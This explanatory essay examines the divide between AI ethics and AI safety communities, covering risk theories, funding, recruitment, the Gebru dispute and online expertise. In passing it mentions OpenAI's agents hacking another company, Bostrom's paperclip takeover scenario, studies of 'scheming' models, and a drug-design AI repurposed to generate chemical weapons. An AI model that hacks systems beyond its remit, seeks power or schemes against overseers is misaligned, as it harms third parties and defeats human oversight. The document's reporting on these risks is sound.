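Only the court case and the superintelligence fit the usual picture of two camps. The poisons are a real possibility. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which researchers repurposed an AI system for designing medicines, and it generated thousands of potential chemical weapons. Prunkl and Whittlestone were most interested in problems like the loss of privacy, where systems already in use may have lasting effects. They worried that such problems belonged to neither community, since one studied current systems and the other studied the distant future. They classed the AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, as focused on current systems and immediate effects. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI worked mostly on long-term effects, but it studied systems at every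 level of capability.

The four dimensions clarify the disagreement but don't resolve it. Prunkl and Whittlestone admit that the most extreme harms tend to be the least certain, and they suspect this tension is a central cause of the divide. Someone who wants solid evidence and someone who wants to prevent the worst outcome will choose different projects even after they agree on what their terms mean.

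Those who tried to reconcile the two communities also came largely from the existential-risk side. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Prunkl at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A sceptic in the ethics community may have seen their invitation to stop arguing about existential risk as a request to concede. In 2022 Aaronson remarked that the two communities despised each other, which suggests that the invitations had limited success.

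### Decisive and accumulative risk

A later proposal, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), treats one set of harms as a possible cause of the other. It distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or causes an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip machine, a single superintelligent system that acquires computers, uses them to become more capable, and so acquires still more, until nobody can stop it.

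An accumulative risk builds up through smaller, survivable disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh's example is a story set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In the story, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust official information or one another, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

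No machine in the story has the goal of taking over the world, and a healthier society might have survived the blackout. The ethics community had been documenting several of the contributing harms for years. If the story is plausible, work on surveillance or disinformation is also work on existential risk, and the two communities have less reason to compete. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI, and for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data.

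Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example shows that a shock can spread quickly, but the world recovered from the pandemic, and her hypothesis requires a permanent collapse. She also responds to the objection that so many interacting causes are impossible to predict, arguing that this complexity is realistic and that simulations and better monitoring could make it easier to study. Until somebody builds them, the accumulative hypothesis is open to the same criticism that Bostrom faces, that there is too little evidence for it.

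Kasirzadeh's account may also be less satisfying to the ethics community than it seems. She notes that not every social harm has existential implications, and argues that a harm matters to existential safety only to the extent that it weakens the systems that hold society together. If police arrest a man because of a faulty face match, the arrest may have no measurable effect on the resilience of civilisation. Researchers who took up his case because he was wronged would need another reason to prioritise it.

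## Money, jobs and recruitment, 2017–2026

Early in 2017 donors committed similar sums to AI ethics and AI safety. In January the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others announced a $27 million fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI, based mainly at Harvard and MIT. In March Open Philanthropy promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and took a seat on its board in the hope of influencing its approach to safety. By 2026 some individual grants for AI safety were larger than either of these. A few donors supplied most of the money for AI safety, and it paid for a system of finding and training recruits that AI ethics has never had.

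### How people enter AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied this system in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on web forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, meaning a network whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge and apply both to policy. Princeton CITP, where they did the research, lists four settings in which they observed this community: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

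The best-known source of career advice is 80,000 Hours, which ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In an interview on the Overthink podcast (*Episode 101*), Ahmed explains that neglectedness favoured AI safety because the advisers held that everybody was working on ethics and nobody on existential risk, so one more person would make more difference to work on existential risk. The organisation's job board sent readers to OpenAI and Anthropic, and later to Microsoft and the British government. Ahmed objects that AI safety has since received too much money to be called neglected.

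The same reasoning makes recruiting attractive. *Now what*, a LessWrong post on building the field, describes a classic "pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who brings in two people like herself has doubled her impact. The post admits that if everyone recruits, nobody is left to do the research.

Many people joined as much for the community as for the ideas. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Some wanted a place to discuss the subject without being thought odd. She had also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they didn't really identify with the movement and just liked the community.

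The work is urgent to members because of their forecasts of when AI will match people at most tasks. They make these on public forecasting sites and in long reports such as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 analysis, which she wrote at Open Philanthropy to help it decide how to spend its money. A student who expects such systems in three years rather than 30 has no time for a doctorate. A forecast that few outsiders have checked can redirect careers and grants. But the insiders' forecasts have not done badly. Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving, admits in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people who expected rapid progress had been much more accurate than he had.

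Much of the research appears first on the forums, where readers build on one another's drafts. Ahmed saw a lot of unpaid work there, alongside company jobs she thought might pay $400,000 a year. She also wondered why useful, ordinary engineering, such as marking ChatGPT's output as machine-written, had to come with a story about saving humanity.

Prize competitions pay for answers and help organizers find talented people they don't already know. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, offered up to $50,000 for ideas on how to make an AI system report what it knows. That September the FTX Future Fund, a new grant-maker, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI. By paying outsiders to challenge its views, the fund showed that it was open to outside criticism, although its staff set the questions and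 terms.

The study by Ahmed and colleagues describes how these activities support one another, but its design limits what it can show. Committed members gather at all four sites, so anyone who looks there will find shared jargon and mutual encouragement. The researchers deliberately left out other communities, so the study can't show whether AI ethics, which has its own conferences and required reading, is any more open. Reading a forum also can't show how much a post influenced a minister or a newspaper editor. Ahmed once worked at the AI Now Institute and has her own position in the dispute, which is that policymakers should spend their time on present-day harms.

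### FTX, Coefficient Giving and the AI companies

Ahmed and her colleagues began their study because of a sudden influx of money. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund for longtermist projects, and by the end of June it reported committing $132 million to AI, pandemics and other causes. Some of the grants paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the professors saw this as just another grant and did not look into the ideology behind it.

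In November 2022 Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. Grantees lost money they had counted on, and some feared FTX's creditors would reclaim grants they had already spent. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Ahmed had asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the community had dissolved by 2023, but the community kept growing.

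It could do so because it had an older and larger donor. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Published figures for its AI spending vary a good deal because they cover different things. The first five rows below come from Berger's letter and from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The last comes from *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving mainly funds.

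| What the figure covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 2024 | $46 million |
| Technical safety research | 2025 | $157 million |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 2024 | $168 million |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 2025 | $351 million |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 2026, expected | Over $1 billion |
| Groups "navigating transformative AI" | January 2024 to about the end of 2025 | Over $205 million |

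Coefficient Giving's own totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, two and a half times the figure in Transformer. Funders often publish grants months after approving them, which may explain part of the gap. The field's budget is probably larger than the lower figure, and neither figure includes money from other donors or what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Funding grew faster in 2026. Coefficient Giving (2026) said in a spring job advertisement that it planned to spend about $1 billion on AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together, but later in the year it expected to spend more than that on AI alone. In August it committed $352 million, a million more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million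 towards an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

The next donors may be the people who build AI systems. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). One percent of that sum would roughly match Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget for 2026. Many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism (AFP, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026), but global health and animal charities also hope for the money. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

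This wealth makes AI safety research awkwardly dependent on AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (September 2026) highlighted the position of Redwood Research, a non-profit whose chief scientist had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Redwood relies on grants from Coefficient Giving, and the next large increase in such funding depends on how well AI companies' shares sell. That doesn't make Redwood's findings wrong, but a field that may one day have to recommend stopping a product would be safer with donors who did not own part of the company selling it.

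### MATS and the size of the field

The best-known training programme is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. It began as a side project of some students connected with Stanford, who received $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. The first group had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes several groups a year, each of around 100 people, and admits between 4 and 7 percent of applicants. Transformer reports that applications grew about twentyfold in three years. According to MATS, more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is weaker evidence of the programme's effect than of where its alumni work, because such a selective programme can choose people who would have entered the field anyway.

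A common view in AI safety is that its talent pipeline is "over-optimized for researchers", according to guneyulasturker, an Effective Altruism Forum user who wants to build a similar field around the welfare of AI systems. Governments and the press also need people who understand the subject, and a programme modelled on a research laboratory is poorly suited to training them.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) offers the most detailed public estimate of the field's size. It estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. The 2025 figures add up guesses of how many safety staff each organisation had, based on its website. An AI tool helped with the search for organisations.

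These numbers are rough. One reader pointed out that the list omits academics who study safety outside safety organisations. Another noted that it counted 25 people at the Cambridge centre where he worked, though perhaps a quarter of them dealt with advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice. The list also includes 50 staff of the European AI Office and 15 each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which study the social effects of systems in use. The growth figures for AI safety therefore include some people whom others would place in AI ethics.

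### Stochastic parrots and Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

AI ethics had no equivalent of MATS. Most of its researchers earned a doctorate in computer science, law or a social science, presented their work at FAccT, and then looked for jobs at universities, advocacy groups or technology companies. The companies paid best and had the systems that researchers wanted to examine. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

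In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and her student Angelina McMillan-Major, among others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) asks whether language models can be too big. It raises four main concerns:

- **Cost:** training large models uses a great deal of energy and money, and the people who suffer most from climate change are among the least likely to benefit.
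- **Data:** text from the internet over-represents some people. Surveys had found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men, and that at most 15 percent of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls.
- **Direction of research:** effort spent on ever larger models is effort that nobody spends on understanding language.
- **Deception:** a model strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without reference to meaning, like a parrot with a random element ("stochastic" means random). Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust what they read.

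In November 2020 a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru replied that she would remove her name if the company told her who had reviewed the paper and how. Otherwise, she said, they could agree on a date for her to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, criticising Google's diversity efforts. On 2 December she learned that she no longer worked at Google.

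Gebru said Google fired her for criticising its technology and its treatment of minority staff. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, wrote that she had resigned. He said her team had submitted the paper for review a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers at such short notice. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

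The two sides agree on most of the events but disagree on whether an employee resigns by saying she will leave at a later date unless her employer meets her conditions. Google ended her job at once instead of waiting for that date. Dean's scientific complaint had some merit. The paper repeats an estimate that one method of designing a language model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Google researchers later calculated that the true figure was nearly 90 times lower. But a conference can correct such an error through its usual process, and the paper's points about data do not depend on it. The comparison to parrots has held up less well, because by early 2026, as Berger observes in the letter, models were doing substantial engineering by themselves.

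Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her own departure, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR, with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. She wanted researchers to be able to study AI from wherever they lived, without a technology company's permission.

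Between 2022 and 2024, several technology companies cut or disbanded teams working on AI ethics or safety. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he dismissed most of the team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last seven, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up the group it had set up to control superintelligent systems, less than a year after announcing it.

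### Who pays for AI ethics

Charitable foundations have since tried to provide a steadier income. In October 2025 Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, committed $500 million. *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet* (Cummings, 2026) describes this as a five-year programme. The coalition made its first grants in May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). It gave $8 million to organisations and set aside another $10 million for an open competition. DAIR and the AI Now Institute received $500,000 each.

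Humanity AI's $500 million over five years is not directly comparable with Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving's total is for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, while Humanity AI's money is also for journalism, education and workers' rights, and its first recipients include the Council on Foreign Relations. Grants to single research organisations are easier to compare. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, 140 times DAIR's grant from Humanity AI. Redwood needs expensive computing and DAIR has other funders, but those facts could not plausibly account for the whole gap.

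Government money looked more evenly split. The US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with Amazon from 2019, and later one of the same size on safety with Open Philanthropy. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at most tasks, receives far more funding than work on everyday harms, but she gives no figures. The record of research grants from private donors supports a similar claim about AI safety and AI ethics, but nobody has added up the university salaries and the funding from legal charities and research councils that pay for much of AI ethics.

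Each community also has reason to distrust the other's funders. AI ethics researchers took salaries from Google and Microsoft, and Amazon helped pay for research on fairness while selling face recognition. Safety researchers took money from a cryptocurrency fraudster, although most of them had no way of knowing about the fraud.

### Who is missing

Data on the sex and race of people who do AI safety work are poor. The 2025 count of the field lists organisations, so it gives no breakdown by either. Surveys of effective altruists by the research group Rethink Priorities in 2020 and 2022 found that at least two thirds of respondents were men and about three quarters were white, but most effective altruists do not do technical research. AI safety recruits heavily from computer science, mathematics and physics, where men are a large majority. In 2018 the company Element AI estimated that women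 made up 12 percent of authors at three leading machine learning conferences. The share of women in technical safety work may be higher or lower than that, and a training programme with thousands of applicants could easily publish figures.

AI ethics has many prominent women, among them Gebru, Mitchell, Buolamwini, Bender and Crawford. By contrast, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, all men. These examples don't establish the proportion of women in either field. Gebru and Mitchell also lost their jobs at Google despite their prominence.

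Both communities are centred on rich countries. Chinese organisations account for 45, or 4 percent, of the 1,134 full-time posts in the 2025 count, and no organisation on the list is based in Africa, Latin America or India. Part of this reflects gaps in the search, since one reader suggested checking Chinese research institutes for missing names. Transformer describes a field so concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area that a promising student in Nairobi would find it hard to meet people in it socially.

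FAccT has a similar problem in what it studies. In *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), Septiandri and colleagues examined 128 of the conference's papers from 2018 to 2022 that drew on human participants from identifiable countries. All participants came from Western countries in 84 percent of these papers, and from the United States alone in 63 percent. These figures describe where the participants came from, not where the researchers lived, but they are uncomfortable for a community that asks whom a system leaves out. Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed papers from FAccT and AIES in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) and found that most had commendable aims but that their treatment of harm to marginalised groups was often shallow.

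The people who label training data are largely absent from both sides of the debate. Ahmed, drawing on a lecture by Gebru, told Hendrix that these workers earn very little and have to look at disturbing material. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, said in the same conversation that such people are hard to bring in because social scientists' methods for learning what a community needs are local and slow, while a language model's makers offer one product to everybody.

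### The charge of insularity

Critics say that the safety community has become a closed circle in which the same people supply the money, the research and the praise. Transformer gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. METR hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving, and began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, later took a senior post at the US government's AI testing body, and is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Berger mentions in a footnote to his letter that his wife now works at MATS.

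Ahmed told Hendrix that the community has the opposite of a culture of disclosure, and that she had seen forum posts advising people to play down their links to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, the large funder, has often been franker. When it announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it stated that its director was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and shared a house with Amodei and Christiano. Such disclosure helps readers judge a grant for themselves, but it doesn't transfer the decision to someone with fewer ties to the recipient.

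Dependence on one funder can also discourage criticism. *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which someone writes a post that annoys a grant officer, who silently holds a grudge and later turns down the writer's application. The writer would never find out about the grudge, so it makes sense to be careful in advance, even if no grant officer actually abuses their power.

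Some AI safety specialists also consider their own community insular. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, lists insularity and too much reliance on theoretical arguments among the mistakes they thought the community had made. The sample is small, but the interviewees had little to gain from saying this.

Defenders argue first that a close network works fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time at the current pace of AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that hiring someone he already knew saved him from having to vet a stranger. The 12-day grant to Tsimerman is an example of this speed. Hobbhahn's argument is a good reason to post results before peer review, as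 most machine learning researchers do. Altair's argument justifies his own choice to hire people he knows, but it is a poor reason for a whole field to hire that way if it wants new ideas.

The other defence is that AI safety researchers had to review one another's work because universities had rejected the subject and nobody else would review it. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that most academics until recently regarded the subject as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". *Diary of a Doomer* describes the same contempt.

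This explains how the separate world began, but it explains less well why it continues. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and Ohio State's *Event Recap* mentions that Schmidt Sciences awarded $500,000 to three of the university's researchers for work on AI safety. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

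Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, keep rediscovering existing methods. In 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere compared studies of "scheming" AI with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. They worried that a small, overlapping group of authors who expected to find rogue behaviour might over-interpret ambiguous results. They wanted better controls because they took the danger of rogue AI seriously. A commenter replying to guneyulasturker's post criticised the assumption that any capable system must resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a will to survive.

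Other evidence points to a more open field. *What holds AI safety together* counts 1,815 authors at 363 institutions across 200 safety papers. Over 95 percent belong to one connected network, with academics and company researchers in distinct clusters. However, the compilers started with landmark papers and followed prominent researchers and recommended reading lists, so they were bound to find people with links to one another.

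*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats Ahmed and colleagues' warning that a small group relying on trust and reputation may come to think alike. To address this without slowing research, it proposes requiring researchers to share their materials and document how others can verify a claim. An outsider could then check a result without knowing anyone involved. This would help with experiments, which can be rerun, but much less with forecasts or funding decisions.

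AI ethics also has closed circles. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that she knew of papers about power in the AI industry that had trouble getting published, and asked around for more. Her co-editor, Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the computing community. The contributors then reviewed one another's work.

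## Social media and who counts as an expert, 2018–2026

Machine learning researchers usually read an important paper before anyone has reviewed it, and many have formed an opinion of it by the time the reviewers decide. The authors post it as a preprint on a public server, someone with a large following on Twitter (now X) links to it, and colleagues share the link. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that "the big papers at a conference, people have usually already seen on Twitter".

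A repost is a quick judgement, often by someone who has read only the abstract, but the number of reposts is public. Follower counts also serve as a credential. A stranger, such as a student choosing whom to read, can see that thousands of people found someone worth hearing, but not whether they came for the research, the jokes or the name of a famous employer. Journalists look for sources on the same platforms, so a following can lead to quotations in the press, which bring more followers. The result is perceived expertise, the standing as an expert that an audience grants someone, which may differ from that person's research record.

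### The blurred photograph of Barack Obama

On 20 June 2020 a Twitter user gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns blurry faces into sharp ones, and it produced the face of a white man. PULSE searches the faces that a separate image generator can make until it finds one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk. It cannot recover the original face, because many different faces look the same once they are blurry enough.

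Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, explained on Twitter that the program made everyone look white because its training photographs mostly showed white people. He wrote that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, then at Google, replied that she was sick of this framing: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) recounts that she told him to listen to scholars who had studied the subject, including Ruha Benjamin, who had just spoken at a conference where he was president. LeCun answered with a thread of 17 tweets that listed other sources of bias, such as a model's objective and the way people deploy it, and ended by asking for a "non-emotional and rational"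 discussion. Gebru wrote that she had better things to do.

There was evidence for both sides of the technical dispute. The PULSE team added a passage to its paper citing a study of computer-generated faces in which 73 percent looked white and 10 percent Black, which supports LeCun's suspicion about the data. But the artist Mario Klingemann used the same generator and the same blurred photo of Obama, and got more non-white faces by starting the search from different random points. Press coverage preserved in the AI Incident Database cited his tweet as evidence that the search procedure might be to blame. LeCun also thought that engineers who deploy products needed to take more care than researchers who write papers. Gebru's side considered this the larger mistake, because engineers often build on what researchers release.

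Onlookers argued mostly about whether LeCun or Gebru was the greater expert. In replies collected by the online AI magazine The Gradient, one person told LeCun that Gebru "IS the expert we all look up at", while another wrote that if anyone was an expert on bias in machine learning, it was LeCun, the Turing Award winner. LeCun said the thread was for readers who knew much less about these issues than Gebru did. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objected that he had lectured a Black woman scholar without asking her a single question and then told her to control her emotions. His defenders thought a mob was punishing him for arguing politely. LeCun apologised on 25 June for the way he had communicated. Gebru replied that his way of communicating had become the story because it was part of a pattern of marginalisation. Three days after his apology, LeCun left Twitter, asking people to stop attacking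 her and his other critics.

The week of argument on Twitter drew thousands of likes and reposts, and some of it was useful. Within days, it prompted the PULSE team to publish a "model card", which peer review had not done. Model cards are standard summaries of a model's limits that Gebru had helped to invent the year before. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* called it unsettling that someone with LeCun's privilege would argue technical matters while ignoring a Black colleague's work.

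LeCun was never part of the AI safety community and later became one of its best-known opponents. Gebru was asking the leaders of machine learning to recognise a speciality they had not studied. Stuart Russell had met much the same resistance from them, so the AI ethics and AI safety communities shared this grievance.

### Two accounts and their effect on citations

A popular account can also help a paper whose authors have no following. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tried to measure this effect. They looked for X users with a large audience who regularly shared other people's new preprints and did not mainly promote themselves, and found only two, AK (@_akhaliq) and Aran Komatsuzaki. The data run from December 2018 to October 2023. Half of the papers the two shared had appeared less than a day earlier.

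Shared papers might get more citations simply because they are better or their authors are famous. Weissburg and colleagues therefore looked for a match for each shared paper among papers that neither account had shared. A match had to come from the same year and the same conference or journal, cover a similar topic, and have a similar number of authors with similar citation records. They found matches for about three quarters of the shared papers.

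| Account | Matched papers | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 |

As a check on quality, they compared conference reviewers' scores. Both papers had public scores in 939 of 7,222 pairs, and the shared papers did not score significantly higher.

The researchers then estimated how much sharing raises a paper's chance of being highly cited. Before any correction for hidden differences between papers, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations, 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. They used the review scores again to make the correction, reasoning that unmeasured merit should raise both scores and citations, while a tweet should raise only citations. They therefore subtracted the difference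 in the chance of a high review score from the difference in the chance of being highly cited. The corrected effects were smaller, but all remained statistically significant.

This correction works only if the hidden differences affect citations and review scores equally. A striking demonstration or convenient free software can attract citations to a paper without impressing reviewers, and people who run popular accounts are probably good at spotting such papers. The method also assumes that reviewers are not influenced by what they have seen on Twitter. Weissburg and colleagues mention randomised trials in other fields that found no significant effect of tweets on citations, though those trials involved accounts with far fewer followers. AK and Komatsuzaki probably cause some extra citations, but the difference in medians likely exaggerates how many.

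The study covers machine learning in general and does not compare AI ethics with AI safety, so it cannot show whether a post helps a paper on biased face recognition more than one on deceptive models. It does show how few people choose which papers to promote, since AK also shared 65 percent of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared. Both accounts consistently favoured papers from American institutions, although the affiliation data are patchy and Weissburg and colleagues do not allege deliberate bias. About 80 percent of the first authors whose gender they could infer were men, slightly more than the 77 percent among new computing PhDs in the United States.

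### Admission to the Alignment Forum

Some safety researchers wanted a place where popularity with strangers counted for less. In 2018 the team behind LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum, which anyone can read. According to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, only about 50 to 100 members can post and comment without review. Working on alignment professionally does not guarantee membership, "even if you are doing really great work". The moderators usually admit someone only after several existing members are excited about that person's research. They advise newcomers to write on LessWrong, since members can promote posts from there to the Forum.

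The moderators are strict mainly because of that power of promotion, and they regard a member as more a curator than an author. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an academic who had applied three times without an answer complained about the process. The applicant had co-written a post that appeared on the Forum but could not reply to comments there, and reached the moderators only through a personal contact. A moderator apologised and blamed a software bug for the blocked replies. He explained that applications were used as information for future rounds of invitations and did not normally get a response. Almost every researcher the founders consulted had said they would not join an open forum, because the quality of discussion on such sites was so low.

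The moderator added that most academic discussion takes place behind closed doors too. The applicant replied that anyone may submit a paper to a conference, and that getting a safety paper into one had been easier than getting a post onto the Forum. Membership that depended so heavily on trust could look like an "old boys' club". In an earlier thread, *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator had said that the likely ways to get invited included writing good comments on LessWrong, attending the right event, and being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work.

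The rule helps busy researchers, who can expect every post on the site to be worth reading, but it is hardest on critics from outside. A sociologist who thinks alignment researchers have misunderstood power would first have to win an audience on LessWrong, which many academics distrust. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, warned LessWrong users that some established researchers place them at the peak of "mount stupid", the stage at which beginners are most sure of themselves. On Twitter, by contrast, Gebru could answer LeCun without anyone's permission.

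### How researchers decide whom to call an expert

Researchers who study online expertise, like the Forum's moderators, have to decide whom to include. For *Exploring the dynamics of interaction about generative artificial intelligence*, Hara, Kim and colleagues selected posts on X about ChatGPT and similar tools by users whose profiles contained the word "scientist", "researcher" or "professor". They collected 50,487 posts by 15,291 people, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2023. Legal specialists were the largest group, at 17.9 percent, followed by people in business at 15.6 percent and AI scientists at 15 percent.

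This definition counts a law professor trying ChatGPT for the first time as an expert, but excludes an engineer who helped build it unless the engineer's profile contains one of the three words. That makes it a very poor measure of research knowledge. It is a more reasonable measure of perceived expertise, since other users see the same profile and have little else to judge by.

Hara and colleagues also sorted 99 expert posts and 901 replies by the writer's role. Experts who helped people or passed judgement on something got more likes and reposts, but the statistical model implies that experts' posts correcting a mistake got about a sixth as many likes as their other posts. Members of the public who made corrections in the replies got more than twice as many likes as other repliers. Audiences may dislike it when experts correct them, but 99 posts are too few to establish that, and the model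 did not account for follower counts.

An amateur project posted on the Effective Altruism Forum let the network choose its authorities. Its compiler picked about 50 Twitter accounts that he thought had high-quality discussions of AI, looked at whom they followed, and worked outwards. An account scored highly if other high-scoring accounts followed it. He used AI to remove people who seldom discussed the subject, and also excluded organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, whom he considered too popular to be informative. He then collected about 400,000 tweets from the top 740 or so accounts, had an AI model summarise each person's views, and sorted the summaries into five groups:

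- People who expect human-level AI within about ten years and trust institutions and technical safeguards to make it safe.
- People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default.
- People who want to reach human-level AI by building ever larger models.
- People who want developers to release their models openly.
- Sceptics who doubt that language models will lead to general intelligence and want more attention to present-day harms.

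The results of this method depend heavily on the starting list. Suppose that 45 of the 50 original accounts belonged to people who discuss superintelligence and five to people who audit algorithms. A researcher followed by all five auditors would begin with five links, while a minor safety blogger followed by a third of the others would begin with 15. The blogger's followers would then bring in their own friends. The limit on followers also removes the people whom the public is most likely to regard as authorities. The resulting leaderboard shows whom a particular circle listens to, but it is a poor guide to who knows the most about AI or who reaches the most people.

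On this map, AI ethics shares a group with technical sceptics, although a person can study discrimination and also expect rapid AI progress.

A companion analysis compared posts about AI on Bluesky, whose users lean left, with posts on Donald Trump's Truth Social. It reported that 64 percent of claims on Bluesky were very negative about AI, against 15 percent on Truth Social. A reader pointed out that the accompanying graph seemed to show 64 percent of Bluesky claims as only somewhat negative, and a larger share of very negative claims on Truth Social. The analyst conceded that the work was exploratory and that the Truth Social data were poor. He was more confident that Bluesky had hardly any posts in favour of AI.

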